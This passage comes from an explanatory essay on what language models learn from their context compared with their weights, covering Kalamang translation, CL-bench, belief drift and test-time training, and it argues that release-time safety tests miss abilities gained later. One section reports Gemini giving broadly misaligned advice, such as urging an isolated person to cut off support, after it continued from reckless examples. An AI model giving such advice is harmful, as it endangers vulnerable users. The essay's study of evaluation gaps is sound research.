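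The network could make the inference from context with suitable training. It learned to do so when training also included questions about distant pairs. Practice at fitting lines in context had the same effect, apparently because it taught the network to place items on a scale.

Geerts and colleagues also tested large language models and found that they made better inferences when the statements agreed with real-world knowledge. They interpret this as an advantage for information in the weights. This is weaker evidence than the results from the small networks, because a model can give an answer already stored in its weights without inferring it from the statements.

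So neither learning from the prompt nor learning by training has a fixed style of generalisation. Gemini probably did well when the information was in the prompt because writers often state facts and then draw conclusions from them, and training on their text rewards a network for doing the same.

### A language from one book

Invented facts allow careful control, but people more often learn from documents written for another purpose. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test that uses such documents. A model receives a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, and has to translate between Kalamang and English. Ruder's *True Zero Shot MT* reports that fewer than 200 people speak the language and that language models' training text contains almost none of it.

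Tanzer and colleagues also had a linguist do the task with the same material. They scored translations by chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report the scores for translation into Kalamang in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*. The first model scored 45.8 and the linguist 57.0. That model could not fit the whole book in its context. Gemini 1.5 Pro could, and scored 59.1 in 2024. Meta's *Llama 4* lists a score of 54.0 for its larger Maverick model with half the book and 50.8 with all of it, so adding the other half seems to have made translation into Kalamang worse.

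The claim that Gemini surpassed a human rests on a two-point difference from one person's score. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) adds that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person could learn from the test sentences while working through them. That person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, also rated the translations, including their own. Still, the scores show that a model can gain a useful amount of a nearly unknown language from its prompt.

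#### Examples and explanations

To find out which part of the book was responsible, Aycock and colleagues separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the results with chrF++, which also measures whole words and their order, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
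|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples chosen to match the words in the sentence | about 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English, and provided 19.8 of the 23.4 points that the whole book added for translation into Kalamang. In the last row, a prompt less than a hundredth as long as the book did better than the book in one direction and almost as well in the other.

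On their own, the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 11.6 points. But Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict the scores from the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The explanations mention some Kalamang words, so they may have helped as an inefficient word list. The statistical fit leaves little evidence that the rules themselves helped, though it can't exclude a small benefit.

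In Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the models' training data, the examples generally matched or outperformed the whole book. The Guarani book lowered Gemini's score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. Shaw and colleagues later tested Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers, and evaluated the results with both automatic scores and native speakers' judgments. Translated sentences again helped most. A grammar alone was better than nothing, but not sufficient.

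Gemini could use some grammatical information when it came in a more suitable form. Aycock and colleagues replaced the book's explanations with a list of standard features, such as the usual word order. Gemini was best at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it had both this list and the examples, but it did at most three percentage points better than with the examples alone.

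Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that people and models differ here, because people tend to learn problem-solving more efficiently from worked examples with explanations than by discovering the rules themselves. This comparison needs caution because the Kalamang book is a reference work for linguists and was not meant to teach the language. The linguist in the original test had the explanations and the examples together, so we can't tell from the score how much a person would gain from either part. A beginner with one afternoon to translate fifty sentences might also turn straight to the examples.

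The result still matters for the question of learning. To apply a rule from an explanation, a model has to work out what a general statement implies for a particular sentence, whereas it can copy words almost directly from a matching example. These models evidently did more copying. However, they are now old, and a model that reasons at length before it translates may use a rule better.

### New rules and knowledge in long documents

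*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a wider range of documents. Experts wrote 500 contexts with information that models were unlikely to know, including the legal system of a fictional country, the rules of new games and manuals for unfamiliar products. They invented material, altered real material or chose obscure and very recent sources. Each context came with several tasks, 1,899 in all.

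Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. These figures are from February 2026 and do not describe current models, which have improved greatly on other tests, including the unfamiliar games.

The scores are low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of a task's requirements, and a task has 16.6 on average. If a model met each requirement independently with a probability of 92%, it would meet all of them about 0.92^16.6 ≈ 25% of the time, so a score of 23.7% is compatible with answers that are mostly right. *ContextGuard* (2026) also notes that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still fail by missing a few scattered requirements.

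In one task, the context contained documentation for the software that ran a fleet of delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out a compulsory airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements. The model had clearly taken in some of the documentation, but it got no credit for this because the scoring was all-or-nothing.

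A second result is more informative about learning. When the researchers removed the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks. Its successes therefore depended almost entirely on facts in the documents rather than facts already in its weights. Dou and colleagues point out that the skills needed to use the facts in the documents, such as reasoning about a legal case, came from training.

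Dou and colleagues also conclude that models find it harder to infer laws from data than to apply rules stated in a document. Models averaged 11.8% on tasks based on data or simulations, roughly six points below the other kinds of task. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall score. It did worse on observational records, where it solved 16.8%, and in simulated environments. Tasks based on data or simulations also had the longest contexts on average, and every model tested for the effect of length did worse on longer inputs. The evidence that models are generally weak at inferring laws from data is therefore mixed.

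Many of the failures seem to involve information that the document states outright. Dou and colleagues found that 55.3% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context and 61.5% misapplied something; some did both. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their sources and found explicit statements for 71.6%. It also tested twelve methods of helping models with such documents, which gave only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

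All these scores are for models. Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as an ability people naturally have. That is generally true, but a person who read a 60-page manual once would also miss some of sixteen requirements.

### With and without the text

In the Kalamang experiments, Aycock and colleagues also compared the two routes directly by fine-tuning several models on the book's example sentences. A translation model with 1.3 billion weights scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang with none of the book in its prompt, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse than Gemini into English, at 28.6 compared with 34.4. The training took about an hour on one graphics processor.

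Gemini itself did 6 to 12 points worse when fine-tuned on those sentences than when given them in the prompt, which fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues. The researchers suspect that Gemini's earlier training to follow instructions made it harder to adapt. The small translation model's success may therefore be due as much to its specialised training on other languages as to receiving the sentences through fine-tuning rather than in the prompt.

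Llama-3.1-8B benefited from both routes together:

| Use of the example sentences | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, with word-by-word analyses | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| In fine-tuning only | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| In fine-tuning, then in the prompt with analyses | 28.8 | 33.1 |

The comparison isn't perfect, because the first row uses a version of Llama trained to follow instructions and the other two start from the base model. But it suggests that fine-tuning gave the model a general familiarity with Kalamang, while the prompt let it look up particular words and constructions.

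The choice between prompting and training depends mainly on whether the text will still be available when the model needs it. If so, putting it in the prompt usually lets the model answer a wider range of questions, including ones nobody foresaw. Otherwise the model has to be trained on the information, and the training data should include the reversals and other consequences that people are likely to ask about.

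The linguist who translated Kalamang had the book open throughout, just as the models had it in their prompts, so the human score also measures what someone can do with the text in view. The linguist would have scored lower with the book closed, but probably not as low as a model without the book in its prompt.

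## What a released model can still learn

Gemini could hardly translate into Kalamang without the grammar book and did much better with it, although its weights were the same both times. Results like this complicate the common argument that thorough testing at release is enough. According to that argument, what a model can do depends on its weights, and developers normally stop changing the weights at release, so a released model can do only what it could already do before.

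### The frozen-weights argument

The argument relies on two meanings of "model". If the model is just the weights, the conclusion is true but of little use. Fixed weights determine how the network responds to every possible context, so it would have responded to any context the same way before release as after. But nobody can test every context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, and some contexts that will matter, such as the manual for a future product, do not exist yet.

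The argument starts from a fact about the weights and draws a conclusion about the whole system people use. That system also includes the context, the computation the model does before it answers, and any notes that software keeps for it. These can all change after release, and so can the system's abilities. For example, Dou and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench, their test of learning from documents, from 21.2% to 23.7% just by setting it to reason for longer.

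Frozen weights limit that system more if the model only recognises tasks than if it learns them. The memorising network that Gibson and colleagues trained could only draw on its stored sources, whatever the context. If a language model worked only in this way, it would be limited to its stored tasks. Testers who found a prompt for every one would have seen everything the model could do, and later users could only find easier ways to reach the same abilities. But testers have no list of the stored tasks and could easily miss some.

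The network that learned to count could predict sequences from a source invented after its training ended. No list of abilities made before release could include that source. Testers could still measure how well the network learns by giving it many new sources and recording how its accuracy rises with sequence length. The results would support predictions about other sources of the same kind, but not about very different material, as tests of the line-fitting networks on rescaled inputs showed.

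Large language models seem both to learn from context and to complete patterns they already know, so testers need to search for a model's existing abilities and measure what it can learn from new material.

### With and without the manual

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* describes a task in which a model must record anomalies in a stream of events. The prompt includes about 40,000 tokens of documentation. One rule in the documentation is that if a reserved event number is missing, the log must contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning".

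If testers try this task before release without the documentation, a capable model may detect the missing number, but it cannot determine the flag, so it fails. If a customer later supplies the documentation, the same model can look up the rule and succeed. Most CL-bench tasks are like this, since a model could solve almost none of them without the documents.

Testing the model without the manual would therefore miss this ability, however cleverly the testers worded their questions. They could have detected it by inventing a manual of similar length and difficulty and testing the model on that. Such a test gives a rough success rate for manuals of that kind, though it can't show whether the model will succeed with a particular future manual.

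Even this test may give too low a figure, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. *Agentic Context Learning* raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench from 22.55% to 28.14% with the same weights and documents. In this method, the model lists the rules its answer must follow, writes a draft, then checks it against the list and corrects it. Without the method, its answers met 76% of the individual requirements, and 281 answers failed only one. With a list of rules from a different task, the model scored below its original result. General criticism of the draft, using the same amount of computation, did not raise the score. The improvement must therefore have come from the task's own rules, which the model could find when asked but often ignored otherwise.

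If testers are worried about a dangerous ability, they also need to know how much the model adds to the document, since someone who has a manual can read it without a model. Comparing people who have only the manual with people who have both would help show this.

### Longer contexts

The simplest way to give a released model new abilities is to put more material in its context. The effect lasts as long as the material stays there, and benefits only the person or organisation that supplied it. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, several companies offer models that can read one to two million tokens at once.

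Computation is one limit on learning from context. A standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the ten-millionth token takes a million times as long as the tenth, as NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026) points out. Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. On CL-bench, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate dropped by more than 20% between the shortest and longest inputs.

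Earlier material can also interfere with a new task. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two numbers. Each training prompt contained only one function. Test prompts gave up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and the network had to predict another value of the quadratic. More linear examples led to larger errors. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. Switching from quadratic to linear functions had similar effects.

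A learner that gives every example equal weight would also recover slowly. Suppose it assumes that y = wx² and chooses w by least squares. It reads (1, 1) and (2, 2), which follow y = x, and then (1, 3) and (2, 12), which follow y = 3x². Its estimate is

w = Σx²y/Σx⁴ = 60/34 ≈ 1.76

If it reads the last two examples a second time, its estimate rises to 2.18, and a third reading raises the estimate to 2.38. A learner that detected the switch would ignore the first two examples and arrive at 3 immediately.

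Rød and colleagues deliberately left switches out of the training, so the networks had no practice at noticing one. The order of training still mattered. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the prompt switched to a quadratic, and those trained on a random mixture throughout recovered slowest. But the first group did much worse when the prompt switched to a linear function, so they may have recovered quickly partly because they had forgotten linear functions.

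The researchers warn against applying their figures to large language models, whose training text changes subject constantly. However, they cite an earlier experiment in which Coleman and colleagues tested the language model Vicuna-13B. The model answered questions about one short story perfectly, but its accuracy fell to about 75% when the context held eight stories. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but removing old ones kept performance stable. Testers who start a new conversation for every question would miss such failures.

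### Changes beyond the task in the prompt

What a model reads can also affect its answers to questions the text was not meant to influence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral, safety and political questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political questions after it read at length. When GPT-5 did its own research, the shift was only 1.7%.

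Geng and colleagues also had the models choose between software tools in situations where the choice implied a position. These choices changed too, by 40.6% for GPT-5 after the debates. The figures are high partly because the safety questions were ones on which two models had disagreed, and answers to borderline questions are probably easier to change. A good argument should also change some answers. These changes make testing harder, because a model's position at the start of a conversation may be a poor guide to its position two hours later.

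In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger jump, from bad advice on one subject to bad conduct in general. They gave models eight examples of reckless financial or sports advice and then asked 64 other questions. When the examples appeared in documents to consult, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. When the same examples appeared as answers to continue from, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher with the financial advice and 31.6 points higher with the sports advice. One misaligned answer advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support. Human raters who did not know which condition an answer came from confirmed the difference.

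The effect was absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, so it is not a general property of language models. Where it occurs, it looks more like recognition than learning. Eight pieces of financial advice contain nothing about loneliness, so Gemini probably recognized a reckless manner it had learned in training and applied it to other topics. Testers could check for this by repeating their usual behavior tests after giving the model the kinds of conversations and documents that users are likely to supply.

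### Notes between sessions

Software can save notes from one session and put them in the context of the next. Transformer, for example, describes Claude's memory as a separate database of information from earlier chats, which Claude can consult without any change to its weights. Such notes last until someone deletes them, and usually help only the user or organisation whose sessions produced them.

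A note helps only if the model writes down the right thing, finds it later and applies it correctly. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time. A mistaken note can also cause the same error in every later session. Good notes can help a lot even within one task. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better in the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness kept more of its earlier reasoning.

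Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve with experience across 301 tasks in six sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 using in-context learning ranks first among the 12 systems on the leaderboard, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, scored 0.185, with the same average gain and a higher cost. The additional software therefore brought no visible benefit, although the difference in reward is small and the benchmark has only six sequences.

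Testers usually evaluate a system with no notes, as a customer finds it on the first day. To estimate what it can do after three months, they would have to give it a long series of related tasks, let it keep its notes, and check whether its performance was still rising at the end.

### Weight updates during use

In test-time training, the model's weights change as it processes text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) had a model predict each token of the user's text and used gradient descent on the prediction error to update the weights after each batch of about 1,000 tokens. They updated only some of the MLP layers, all in the last quarter of the network, and placed a fixed MLP layer beside each one to protect what the model had learned in pretraining. Attention covered only about the last 8,000 tokens, so the model had to store much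 of the information from earlier text in the updated weights.

Ordinary pretraining finds weights that predict well as they are, but these may not be the best starting point for further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore used meta-learning, simulating the updates on each training text and adjusting the starting weights to reduce the error as the updates proceeded. In a toy network without attention, updates helped only slightly without this preparation, but with it the network predicted almost as well as one with full attention. A model's ability to learn through its weights during use therefore depends heavily on its earlier training.

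A model with three billion weights that used this method predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer of the same size, and was 2.7 times faster with a context of 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a pass key hidden in a long text. The table shows how often each kind of model found the key.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of text in the last 8,000 tokens | Limited attention only | With test-time training | Full attention |
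|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

If the key is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the second column gives the chance that the attention layers can still reach it directly. The scores with test-time training follow this column closely, so the weight updates seem not to have helped the model recall an arbitrary key. They improved its general expectations about the text instead. Tandon and colleagues compare this to a student who forgets a lecturer's first word but keeps the intuition from the lecture. This kind of memory would not suit a task that requires recalling an exact flag from a manual.

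Poor recall may not be inherent in the approach. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on a pass-key test with texts eight times as long as those in training. Its models were small, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

The design by Tandon and colleagues resets the changed layers to their starting values between documents, so the learning lasts no longer than a prompt would and helps only the person who supplied the text. NVIDIA reports that the meta-learning needed to prepare the model was 3.4 times slower than ordinary pretraining on short contexts.

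A developer could save the changes, but later updates might overwrite earlier knowledge, and malicious users could teach the model bad behaviour. A more common compromise is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer or customer trains on top of a frozen model. It lasts as long as its owner keeps it, but Transformer notes that it suits small changes better than large new skills.

If the updates persist, the frozen-weights argument fails at its first step, because the model no longer uses the weights that testers examined. Testers would have to let the updating process run on varied material and then repeat their tests.

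### Whether context can replace continual learning

Continual learning means building up knowledge over time without losing earlier knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need to do this by updating their weights. The publication Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel both saw the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others doubted that a special solution was necessary. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

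In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel presents the case for relying on context before arguing against it. New employees often need six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context and learn from it efficiently, it might not need to change its weights. The inefficiency of the original training would also matter less, since the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

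One of Patel's objections is that a store of everything learned from every user would grow without limit, while lessons that stay in separate contexts never improve the model for anyone else. This is a strong argument for putting shared lessons into the weights, but it is weaker for one user's work, where the relevant records may well fit in the context.

He also argues that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise. The evidence for this is mixed. Test-time training improved prediction, but Lampinen and colleagues found that a large model often drew more inferences from facts when they were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them.

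Patel also doubts that a model can learn skills it cannot practise thousands of times in a simulator, such as winning an election or building a company. Developers hope that training a model on tasks it can repeat will teach it to learn these skills within a session. Astra's later success in unfamiliar games gives that hope some support. But the games have fixed rules and respond to every move, whereas a candidate may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

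In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) go further than Patel and write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*". This is true of frozen weights, but too strong for the whole system, which can follow a manual it could not have followed the day before. Their more important point is that human experts direct the models' learning. Engineers choose the data, decide how to train on it and rebuild the model when conditions change, while a child decides from moment to moment whether to watch, try something or ask.

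Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns from observation and System B from action, while System M monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to decide which kind of learning to use and on what data. They describe it as a blueprint that still needs substantial work. Neither a longer context nor the test-time training that Tandon and colleagues used provides anything like System M. Their training updates the weights on every batch of text, whether or not it is worth learning. Google's Titans design comes a little closer because, according to Transformer, a small memory module changes its weights when something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen.

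According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Dupoux and his colleagues also acknowledge that systems that keep adapting could behave unexpectedly, and call for new tests of the ability to learn. Such a test could start with tasks the system fails, provide fixed amounts of material or practice, and measure how quickly its score rises and how much of the gain remains in a new session.
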